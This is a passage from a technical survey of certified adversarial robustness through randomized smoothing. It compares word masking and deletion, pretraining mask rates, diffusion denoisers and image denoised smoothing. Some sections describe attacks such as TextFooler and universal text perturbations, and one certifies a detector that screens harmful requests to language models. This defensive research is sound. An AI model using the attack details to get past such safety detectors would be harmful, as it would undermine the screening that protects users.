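Six of the ten AG News medians and five of the seven SST-2 medians exceed the limit, each by one word. Rounding the number of visible words can lift a few texts just over the threshold at 50%, but not at 40% or below.

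Subtracting one from the number of words certified for each text brings all the medians within the limits and reduces the best median from five words to four on AG News and from two to one on SST-2. The 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal article contain the same algorithm and the same two tables of results.

Removing the approximation for β lowers some of these figures further. If the middle text is 40 words long, a corrected median of 4 at a 90% mask rate implies a vote share of roughly 0.78 to 0.88. With the full Δ, that vote share certifies three or four words. At a 95% mask rate, the implied vote share is about 0.62 to 0.66, which certifies two or three words. On SST-2, the strict radius of the middle text is 0 or 1 at both 70% and 80% mask rates.

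A later experiment supports lowering the original radii by one word. Huang and colleagues retrained RanMASK on AG News for *CERT-ED* and evaluated it on all 7,600 test texts. They report median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at mask rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original tables. They do not state which value of β they used, so the new figures may still include the approximation.

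Their version was also more accurate, at 93.9%, 92.4% and 88.9%, compared with 92.0%, 91.1% and 85.8% in the original. Longer training may explain part of the improvement. They trained for up to 200 passes through the data, stopping once the loss on held-out texts had not improved for 25 passes. The 90% model trained for 105 passes. They also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time.

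### Training on deleted words

CERT-ED applies the same method to deletion. It deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability, joins the remaining words, and trains RoBERTa to label the shortened text. Huang and colleagues used the same starting model and training settings for masking and deletion, so their results are the most useful comparison of the two. The table shows accuracy and median radius when the noise removes 90% of the words. IMDB contains long film reviews, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news articles.

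| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without noise | Masking: accuracy, radius | Deletion: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4%, 4 words | 91.7%, 3 words |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 words | 88.3%, 2 words |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 words | 97.8%, 6 words |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 words | 98.3%, 6 words |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1%, 4 words | 93.2%, 5 words |

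Deletion is slightly more accurate on the four datasets with long texts, and masking is slightly more accurate on AG News. A deletion certificate also covers inserted and deleted words, so its radius is not quite equivalent to a masking radius. For two labels, the CERT-ED condition requires the vote share to be at least 1.5 − ρ^d, where ρ is now the deletion rate. This is nearly the same as the masking condition with the full Δ, so covering insertions and deletions barely reduces the radius.

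The formula also shows where better training could help. At a deletion rate of 90%, the largest possible radius is 6, which requires a vote share of about 0.97. At least half of the SpamAssassin emails reach that radius, so a better base classifier could not raise the median at this rate. On IMDB, the median radius of 2 implies a vote share of roughly 0.69 to 0.77 for the middle review. Raising that share to 0.90 would certify four words instead of two.

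A masked copy contains all the information in a deleted copy, since dropping the [MASK] symbols turns the first into the second. It also shows how many words are missing and where. The best possible classifier would therefore do at least as well with masking as with deletion. RoBERTa often did worse with masking, which points to difficulty in learning from masked text. Huang and colleagues suggest that large numbers of [MASK] symbols may confuse the model.

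The clearest case is IMDB at a rate of 95%, where accuracy was 85.6% with deletion but 50.0% with masking, no better than chance. An average review keeps about 12 visible words either way, and the deletion result shows that these usually contain enough evidence to classify the review, so the masked model must have failed in training. This also makes it less certain that missing sentiment words alone caused the similar collapse on SST-2.

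Text length also affects how masking and deletion compare. Huang and colleagues divided the IMDB reviews into four groups by length and masked or deleted 90% of the words. In the shortest group, averaging 92 words, accuracy was 89.6% with masking and 88.9% with deletion. In the longest, averaging 461 words, it was 81.9% with masking and 87.3% with deletion. Part of this gap may come from RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per input. A masked copy is as long as the original, so the end of a very long review does not fit, while a copy with deleted words usually fits.

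On the shortest quarter of the AG News texts, masking did better by about 1.5 points at the same rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that the spacing of the visible words is more useful when there are few of them.

They also trained deletion models at seven rates between 50% and 99%. At 50%, the median radius was zero on all five datasets, even on LUN, where accuracy was 99.3%. At 60%, the median radius was one word on all five. These results are consistent with the limit, which the published RanMASK medians exceed.

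At the highest deletion rates, results differed sharply between datasets. With 99% of words deleted, accuracy was 84.2% on SpamAssassin, with a median radius of 25 words, and 86.9% on LUN, with a median radius of 19 words. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 68.0%, with a median radius of six words.

AG News accuracy fell to 25.1%, the level of random guessing among four topics. No training method could have helped, because a 38-word text loses all its words in 68% of the copies (0.99^38 ≈ 0.68). The base classifier must give every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote whatever the article was about.

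### Matching the noise to the length of the text

A deletion rate that leaves a short AG News text empty can leave a long email with enough words to classify. For *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues set the deletion rate for a text of n words to 1 − k/n, which keeps about k words on average. They also impose a minimum rate so that short texts can still be certified. With a minimum of 90% on IMDB, k is 23, so the deletion rate is 90% for reviews of up to 230 words and 95% for a review of 460 words.

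Deletion certificates are harder to prove when the deletion rate depends on the length of the text. An attacker who inserts or removes words then changes the rate, so the original and altered texts receive different noise. Huang and colleagues derive a bound for two different rates and check it for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total.

A masking certificate covers only substitutions, which don't change the length of the text. A mask rate that depends only on length is therefore the same before and after the attack, so an engineer could adopt length-dependent masking without changing the proof.

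The results below give accuracy and mean radius, counting misclassified texts as having radius zero. These means are not directly comparable with the medians above. Yelp contains business reviews with five possible ratings. CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words from every text, and AdaptDel deletes at least 90%.

| Dataset | RanMASK at 90% | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
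| Yelp | 57.2%, 0.61 words | 58.6%, 0.75 words | 57.0%, 0.99 words | 56.2%, 0.77 words |
| IMDB | 86.9%, 2.33 words | 88.3%, 2.35 words | 88.0%, 2.86 words | 88.1%, 2.77 words |
| SpamAssassin | 97.7%, 5.09 words | 97.8%, 5.03 words | 97.7%, 6.25 words | 96.9%, 12.35 words |
| LUN | 97.9%, 4.83 words | 98.2%, 4.94 words | 97.9%, 5.65 words | 95.1%, 10.69 words |

AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 14% to 32% over CERT-ED. Some increase was to be expected, because its deletion rate is never lower than CERT-ED's and is higher for long texts. The useful finding is that it loses only 1.6 points of accuracy on Yelp and at most 0.3 on the other datasets.

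For AdaptDel+, Huang and colleagues choose the amount of deletion by experiment. They first train one base classifier on texts with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%. They then group the training texts by length and, for each group, find the average number of remaining words that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a set minimum. They do not retrain the model after the search, so one model works for many noise rates, whereas RanMASK needs a separate model for each.

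On SpamAssassin and LUN, AdaptDel+ more than doubles CERT-ED's mean radius, but much of this gain probably comes from heavier deletion overall. In the earlier experiments, CERT-ED with a fixed deletion rate of 95% already had a median radius of 10 words on both datasets, with accuracy of 97.8% and 96.1%. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% reaches mean radii of 11.58 and 9.64 words, with accuracy of 97.7% and 96.2%. Compared with these results, the extra search in AdaptDel+ adds about one word to the radius and lowers accuracy by about one point.

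On Yelp, adjusting the deletion rate does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. Accuracy without noise is 69.3%, and every smoothed classifier in the table loses more than ten points. Distinguishing a three-star review from a four-star one probably depends on details that seldom survive heavy deletion. Raising AdaptDel's minimum rate from 50% to 95% increases the mean radius from 0.16 to 1.41 words, but accuracy drops from 67.9% to 48.4%.

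### How much the noise in training contributes

These experiments compare only models trained on noisy text, so they do not measure how many certified words that training adds. The CERT-ED paper by Huang and colleagues states that fine-tuning on noisy text gives better results, but it reports no figures for a classifier trained on intact text. A direct test would certify both classifiers with the same masks.

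Zeng and colleagues compared RanMASK with models trained against attacks, but only by running attack programs. On AG News, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa to 15.8%. Adding adversarial examples to the training data raised this to 23.7%. FreeLB, which trains on small harmful changes to the numerical representations of words, reached 24.6%. RanMASK reached 55.1% at a 90% mask rate, although its advantage comes from the combination of noisy training and voting over masked copies.

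Voting can make such results misleading. With BERT and a mask rate of 5%, RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler when it counted votes, but 13.2% when it averaged the model's numerical outputs. TextFooler chooses which words to change by measuring how small edits affect the classifier's scores. When nearly all masked copies receive the same label, the vote counts barely change, so TextFooler gets little information about which words to change. No certificate is possible at a mask rate of 5%, so the higher figure reflects a weakness of the attack.

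Another of their experiments improves resistance to attacks but gives up the guarantee. On SST-2, they used a language model to mask improbable words more often, since an attacker's substitutions tend to be improbable in context. At a mask rate of 30%, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. However, the formula for Δ no longer applies, because the proof requires every set of positions to be equally likely to be masked, and here the attacker's choice of words influences which positions the procedure masks.

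Research on images has also produced training methods for smoothed classifiers. Some train on noisy copies of adversarial images, others penalise disagreement between noisy copies of the same image, and others are designed to enlarge the certified radius directly. The text methods described here use ordinary fine-tuning instead. Penalising disagreement could be useful for text, because the ordinary loss treats each masked copy separately and does not reward a model for moving a particular text past the next threshold. But agreement helps only when the shared label is correct, and a model that gave every text the same label would also show no disagreement.

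An engineer can also adapt a language model without changing its weights, by searching for better prompts. *CR-UTP* (2024) studies universal text perturbations, which are short strings that an attacker can add to many inputs to change the model's answers. Heavy masking is more likely to hide such a string, but it reduces accuracy. *CR-UTP* therefore searches for prompts that keep the model accurate on heavily masked text and combines several of them. The prompts become part of the base classifier, so the argument for the certificate still holds if the engineer fixes them in advance and the noise never depends on them.

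## Pretraining on text with hidden words

Fine-tuning uses only a few of the possible masked copies of each labelled text, so it helps if the model can already interpret incomplete text. The BERT and RoBERTa models used in RanMASK and CERT-ED learned to do this through masked-language-model pretraining, in which they predicted hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text.

### Predicting the hidden words

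BERT's developers trained it by repeating four steps:

1. Take a passage of ordinary text and choose 15% of its tokens at random.
2. Hide most of the chosen tokens behind [MASK].
3. At each chosen position, have the model assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using the text on both sides.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of the original tokens.

*Clinical ModernBERT* (2025), which applies the method to medical text, gives the loss in its usual form:

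L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the chosen positions i.

Here xᵢ is the original token at position i and x̃ is the damaged passage. If two tokens are hidden and the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. This is the same cross-entropy as in fine-tuning, but the text itself supplies the correct answers, so it needs no human labeling.

The encoder is the part of the network that converts text into numerical representations. After pretraining, an engineer replaces the layer that predicts words with a small layer that outputs class labels, then fine-tunes the whole model on labelled texts.

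In the second step, BERT's developers replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. *Punctuation restoration in Swedish through fine-tuned KB-BERT* (2022) explains that they did this to reduce a mismatch, since [MASK] appears throughout pretraining but not in ordinary fine-tuning. RanMASK does not have this problem, because its fine-tuning texts contain [MASK] too.

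Zeng and colleagues chose BERT and RoBERTa because RanMASK hides words in the same way as these models' pretraining. They did not report a comparison with a model that lacked this pretraining, so their results cannot show how much it contributed.

### Far fewer visible words at test time

RanMASK hides words as BERT's pretraining does, but it hides many more of them. In a 40-word text, BERT's procedure chooses six words and turns about five of them into [MASK], while RanMASK at a 90% mask rate hides 36. The base classifier then has to predict a topic from four visible words, whereas in pretraining the model predicted a word from more than 30 others.

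Pretraining commonly hides 15% to 40% of the words, but certification by majority vote requires hiding more than half. The useful rates in Zeng and colleagues' experiments were roughly 70% to 95%. This gap may help explain why RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn from heavily masked film reviews, though it could learn from the same reviews when the words were deleted instead.

### Hiding more words during pretraining

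BERT's developers chose the 15% rate as a compromise. They thought that hiding more words would leave too little context to learn from, and that hiding fewer would waste computation because the model learns only from the words it predicts. Later models, including RoBERTa, kept the rate.

*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares mask rates by pretraining models the size of BERT-large at different rates and fine-tuning each on the same tasks. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and SQuAD asks the model to find the answer in a passage. The table gives accuracy for MNLI and QNLI, and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for SQuAD.

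| Pretraining mask rate | Perplexity | MNLI | QNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 1,141.4 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| No pretraining | not applicable | 61.5 | 60.9 | 10.8 |

At an 80% mask rate, the model has a perplexity of 1,141, which means it is as uncertain about each hidden word as if it were choosing among 1,141 equally likely tokens. It therefore has little chance of restoring the original text, yet after fine-tuning it scores at least 95% as high as the model pretrained at 15%. This is encouraging for certification, because a base classifier needs representations that reveal the label but does not have to recover the exact words. It is less encouraging for a denoiser, which has to fill every gap.

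The best masking rate depended on the size of the model. On average, it was 40% for models with 354 million parameters, 20% for those with 124 million and 15% for those with 51 million. Wettig and colleagues suggest that larger models can handle the harder task. The advantage of a 40% rate over a 15% rate also depended on a short training schedule. When they trained the models for more than four times as many steps, or used RoBERTa's more compute-intensive procedure, the two rates performed about equally well. On the SST-2 test set, the model trained with 15% masking was slightly better even with the short schedule, with 92.8% accuracy against 92.6%.

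Raising the mask rate gives the model more words to predict, which helps training, but it also removes more context, which makes each prediction harder. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by varying the share of words predicted independently of the share hidden. This is possible if, for example, training uses several copies of a sentence with different words hidden in each. Models that predicted 40% of the words with only 5% hidden at a time reached 86.9% accuracy on MNLI and 93.9% on SST-2, compared with 84.5% and 92.8% when all 40% were hidden at once.

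The best pretraining mask rate for certification could be much higher than that result suggests, because a smoothed classifier reads only damaged copies. Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their models on intact text, where a model gains nothing from practice with large gaps. The number of visible words may also matter, not just the rate. Their training sequences were 128 tokens long, so even at an 80% mask rate about 26 tokens stayed visible, over six times the number of visible words in a typical AG News copy at a 90% rate.

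Recent work on encoders still uses masking rates far below those needed for certification. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) studies ModernBERT, a newer family of encoders with an 8,192-token context, and masks 30% of tokens when training a comparison model on the same task.

### Models trained at every mask rate

Masked diffusion language models close the gap in mask rates. They generate text by filling in a sequence of [MASK] symbols over several rounds, so they must predict tokens from almost empty text as well as almost complete text. They closely resemble BERT, but with a variable mask rate. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that their training objective reduces to a weighted version of the masked-language-model loss.

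The best-known example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training sequence, they draw a mask rate t uniformly between 0 and 1 and hide each token with probability t. The loss is the average, over sequences, rates and masks, of

−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden positions i.

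The factor 1/t stops heavily masked sequences from dominating the loss. In a 40-token sequence, a rate of 10% hides four tokens on average and gives each a weight of 10, while a rate of 90% hides 36 and gives each a weight of about 1.1. The total weight averages 40 in both cases. Nie and colleagues point out that this loss, unlike BERT's fixed-rate loss, is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text, which makes LLaDA a proper generator of text.

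LLaDA's pretraining is useful for certification because of the range of its training examples. When the masking rate is drawn uniformly, a 40-token text is equally likely to have any number of hidden tokens from 0 to 40, so on average one copy in 41 hides exactly 36. Among those copies, every set of 36 positions is equally likely, as it is when RanMASK masks 90% of the text. Like BERT, LLaDA also uses the text on both sides of a gap. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes LLaDA's training as preparation for input ranging from nearly intact to completely blank.

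LLaDA is also more capable than BERT or RoBERTa. It scores 65.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.4% for LLaMA3 8B, a conventional model of the same size trained on over six times as much text. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scores 49.8% and LLaMA3 8B scores 57.6%.

The model is less well matched to smoothing than one would expect from its mask rates, for two reasons. First, Nie and colleagues pretrained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens, except for 1% of the data, which they gave random shorter lengths. A full-length sequence with 90% of its tokens hidden therefore still had about 410 visible. Second, when they later taught the model to follow instructions, they masked only the response and left the prompt intact, so this stage had no prompts like one that contains a masked article and asks for its topic. An engineer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning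 the pretrained model on masked articles, or by writing the article and its topic as a single passage and treating the topic as one more hidden word.

No published certificate appears to use a masked diffusion model directly as the base classifier. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion language model to repair each noisy copy of a request, and a language model with fixed instructions then labels the repaired text safe or unsafe. They certify 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, drawing a million noisy copies of each.

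With Llama-3-8B as the detector and each token masked with a probability of 10%, the average certified radius is 1.82 tokens. A guarantee is possible at such a low mask rate because the method, like that of Delattre and colleagues, flags a request if more than 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe, instead of taking a majority vote. Under this rule, a radius of two requires the detector to flag about 99% of the copies before the attack. Recalculating the results with a 50% threshold reduced the average radius to zero.

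Their results at higher mask rates give a better idea of how such a denoiser copes with heavy damage.

| Probability of masking a token | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

At 90% masking, a radius of one requires the detector to flag only slightly more than a tenth of the copies. The average radius over 50 requests was 0.12, so at most six requests met this requirement. For the rest, the detector flagged no more than about a tenth of the copies after denoising. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of a few key words that carry the harmful meaning and that no denoiser can reliably restore. Their instructions also tell the detector to answer "safe" when a request is unclear. The result is therefore weak evidence about news articles, where many words can reveal the topic, but it shows that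 heavy masking can still hurt performance even with a diffusion denoiser.

### Chat models and the [MASK] symbol

Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Their pretraining does not hide words in the middle of a passage, and their vocabularies usually have no symbol for a missing word. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* had to add a mask token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3, a small decoder-only model, to train it on hidden words. The paper also removed the restriction that each position can use only earlier text.

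Without such changes, a chat model processes "[MASK]" as an ordinary string. Its training data may have included articles about BERT that contain the string, and a prompt can explain what it means, but the model has not been pretrained to treat it as a gap. The left-to-right restriction is a smaller obstacle in classification, because the model answers after the text and can then use all the visible words.

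Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion denoiser with chat models instructed to fill in the masked words, and kept Llama-3-8B as the detector. The average radius was zero with Vicuna or Llama-3 as the denoiser. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, and Llama-3 sometimes returned "(no output)". With GPT-4o, a much stronger chat model, the average radius was 2.76, compared with 1.82 for the diffusion model. A usable denoiser can therefore come from specialised pretraining or from a sufficiently capable chat model with detailed instructions.

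The higher radius of 2.76 is only partly an improvement, because the guarantee probably covers some requests that are no longer harmful. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many words an attacker could change in each request before the harmful meaning might be lost, and the average was 2.12, which is below the radius. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the remaining context even after the harmful words are gone.

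### Evidence from noisy, masked images

No study appears to have isolated how much pretraining alone increases the number of changed words a text classifier is certified to withstand. A direct test would compare versions of the same encoder pretrained at several mask rates, along with one that had no pretraining. It would fine-tune every version on the same texts with 90% of the words masked, then certify them all with the same masks. Wettig and colleagues have already done much of this work and released their models.

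Research on images has come closer to such a test. A masked autoencoder is the image counterpart of BERT, and learns to reconstruct an image after most of its square patches have been hidden. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, added noise to this task and certified the resulting classifier. Their method, DMAE, has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel of an unlabelled image.
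2. Hide 75% of the patches.
3. Train an encoder and a small decoder to reconstruct the clean image from the noisy patches that remain.
4. Discard the decoder, add a classification layer and fine-tune on labelled images with Gaussian noise.
5. Certify the classifier with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which adds Gaussian noise and hides no patches.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Each figure is the best result from three noise levels. The denoising system puts a diffusion model in front of BEiT, a separately pretrained image classifier.

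| Base classifier | Parameters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noisy images | 26 million | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DMAE, base size | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| DMAE, large, ordinary fine-tuning | 304 million | 72.6% | 59.3% | 45.8% | 35.9% | 21.8% |
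| DMAE, large | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, the large DMAE model and the denoising system have similar certified accuracy. At 3.0, DMAE's certified accuracy is twice as high, and it has about a third as many parameters. The denoising system is more accurate on unaltered images at the lightest noise level (82.8% against 81.7%).

These rows compare whole systems, so pretraining accounts for only part of the differences. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DMAE separately for each noise level, while the denoising system used BEiT unchanged. Their fine-tuning also penalised disagreement between noisy copies of the same image. Without that penalty (the row marked "ordinary fine-tuning"), certified accuracy is between 1.0 and 7.9 points lower, but still higher than the denoising system's at every radius.

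Three further experiments vary the pretraining itself. In the first, Wu and colleagues froze two encoders of the same size, an ordinary masked autoencoder and DMAE, and trained only a simple classification layer on top of each. At a noise level of 0.25, accuracy was 32.5% with the ordinary encoder and 58.7% with DMAE. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 13.3% with the ordinary encoder to 45.3% with DMAE. Pretraining with the right kind of noise therefore makes an encoder's representations more robust, at least before fine-tuning.

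The second experiment changed only the length of pretraining, and extending it from 700 to 1,100 passes through the data raised certified accuracy in most settings, by up to 2.6 points. In the third, Wu and colleagues took a model pretrained on ImageNet and continued the same pretraining for 50 passes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, before fine-tuning. Certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points, for example from 64.6% to 67.1% at a radius of 0.5. An equivalent for text would be to continue pretraining RoBERTa on unlabelled news with 90% of the words hidden, before the usual fine-tuning.

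Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning can compensate for much of the mismatch between the noise in pretraining and in certification. They pretrained at a noise level of 0.25 and also certified at 1.0, where the base-size encoder reached only 7.6% accuracy when frozen but 58.0% after full fine-tuning. If text behaves similarly, the gap between 15% masking in pretraining and 90% in smoothing may matter much less once the model has been fine-tuned on heavily masked text. The gap would remain a serious problem for models that cannot be fine-tuned.

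Another image defence uses noise that is more like masking. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) keeps one band of the image, removes the rest, and trains a transformer (the type of network used in BERT) on a modelling task with these reduced images before certification. But the transformer also replaces an older network design, and *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that switching to transformers significantly improves certified robustness to patch attacks. A gain over earlier defences therefore can't be credited to the extra training task alone.

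Even the gains from controlled image experiments may not carry over to text. Gaussian noise leaves some trace of every pixel, and neighbouring pixels are similar enough that a model can average much of the noise away. Masking removes everything about a word except its position, and the neighbouring words may not indicate what it was. Wettig and colleagues draw the same contrast for pretraining, noting that a model can often reconstruct an image well with most of its patches hidden, while their language model could not reconstruct text at an 80% mask rate.

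## Placing a separate denoiser before a fixed classifier

Fine-tuning and pretraining both change the classifier's weights, which is impossible for someone who only has access to the model through an online service. A separate denoiser leaves the weights unchanged and makes each noisy copy more like ordinary input before the classifier labels it.

### Why the guarantee survives

Let D be the denoiser, f the fixed classifier, and h(z) = f(D(z)) for a masked copy z. h can serve as the base classifier because the certificate only requires a function that takes a masked copy and returns a label. If the mask hides every changed word, the original and altered texts produce the same z, and therefore the same D(z) and the same label. The rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged, with p now denoting the vote share of h.

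Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Denoised Smoothing* that, for images, the guarantee applies to the denoiser D and classifier f together, not to the original classifier. The procedure must therefore run D both when it estimates p and when it labels texts in deployment. Zhang and colleagues write self-denoising in the same form, with one language model as both D and f.

The proof requires D's output to depend on the text only through the masked copy. D may use the positions of the masks, the length of the text, the mask rate and anything it learned beforehand. It must not use the hidden words, the original text or anything computed from them, such as a summary. It also must not use other masked copies of the same text. At a mask rate of 90%, any given word has a 99.5% probability of being visible in at least one of 50 copies, so a denoiser that pooled them could restore nearly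 the whole text, including the attacker's words.

Some denoisers make random choices, for example by drawing each missing word from a probability distribution. Let r(z) be the probability that f gives the correct label after D has processed z. The vote share is then the average of r(z) over all masked copies. If the mask hides every changed word, r(z) is the same for both texts. On any other copy, r(z) can fall by at most 1, so the vote share still falls by at most Δ(d). This bound requires the denoiser's random choices to be independent of the text and the mask. In their proof for *MaskPure*, a text method described below, Gietz and Kalita (2024) assume a deterministic denoiser, but the guarantee does not require it.

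Each vote needs a fresh mask and fresh random choices. Filling the same masked copy ten times and counting the results as ten votes would invalidate the confidence bound, because votes that share a mask are not independent.

Chen and colleagues use the same averaging argument to compare two kinds of noise. Replacing words at random is equivalent to masking them and then running a crude denoiser, which fills each gap with a random word and occasionally overwrites a visible one. They deduce that, at the same noise rate and vote share, random replacement certifies at least as many words as masking, though the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows. In practice the vote shares differ, and the best possible classifier does at least as well with masking because it could run the crude denoiser itself.

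### Training a denoiser for images

In denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, remove it with a trained network and pass the result to an existing classifier. Earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's changes, but stronger attacks later broke those defences. Denoised smoothing only has to remove the noise that the defender added, and the defender knows how that noise was generated.

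Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the pixels of the denoised image and those of the clean one. The stability loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label the classifier gives the clean image. Neither loss needs human labels, but the stability loss needs access to the classifier's internal calculations. Without that access, they trained the denoiser on other classifiers and found that it still worked on the one they wanted to defend.

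The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The denoisers were trained first on the reconstruction loss and then on the stability loss.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With a denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| With a denoiser trained on this classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% |
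| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |

The denoiser turns a nearly useless certificate into a moderate one, but retraining the classifier does much better. (The last row comes from Salman and colleagues' comparison and is up to three points higher than the figures given earlier for the same method.) The gap between denoising and retraining was narrower on the small images of CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 7% without a denoiser, 56% with one and 59% after retraining.

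They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. In tests on 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each, adding a denoiser raised certified accuracy on every service.

Denoisers trained with the stability loss certified more images than those trained on reconstruction alone, although their output looked worse. One restored picture of an elephant, for example, had strange artefacts.

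### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

Salman and colleagues trained a new denoiser for every noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model instead. Such a model learns to estimate the noise in images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where x is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and α sets the proportions of the two. Smoothing produces x + σε, where σ is the noise level. Choosing α so that (1 − α)/α = σ² and then multiplying the smoothed image by √α gives the form the diffusion model was trained on. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The model then estimates the clean image in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

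The combination of a diffusion denoiser and BEiT reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. BEiT is a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50, so the denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement over 33%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tried a classifier trained only on that dataset. Without fine-tuning, it reached 55.7% at the same radius, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues' best system.

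To find out why a diffusion model does better than a purpose-built denoiser, researchers trained several denoisers on different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 60.1% of denoised images correctly when the denoiser had trained only at that noise level. Accuracy rose to 68.1% with training at three levels, and to 72.3% with the full range used for diffusion models. If text behaves similarly, a denoiser trained at many mask rates should be better than one trained only at the rate used for certification.

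Diffusion models normally generate images in many steps, adding fresh noise at each. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on blurry images denoised in one step than on sharper images denoised in many, because the extra steps added realistic details that were not in the original. The fresh noise may be responsible, since a multi-step method that adds none beat the single step, raising accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8% for one CIFAR-10 classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% for another.

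Content invented by the denoiser matters most when the noise is heavy. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the diffusion system certified 13.1% of images, while the best method that trained its classifier for smoothing certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser sometimes adds features of the wrong class to very noisy images.

### Denoised images are unfamiliar too

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the remaining loss to the denoiser's errors. If the denoiser estimates the noise ε as ε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂), so any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by the noise level σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ.

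The classifier learned from clean images, so it once again receives input unlike its training data, a problem known as covariate shift. Carlini and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues concentrate on the cases where the denoiser's errors mislead the classifier most:

1. Add random noise to a labelled training image, denoise it and measure the classifier's loss.
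2. Adjust the noise slightly in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Add the adjusted noise to the clean image, denoise it again and train the classifier on the result.

They adjust the noise only during training. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected. The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet, and every row uses the same diffusion model.

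| Classifier after the denoiser | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with adjusted noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

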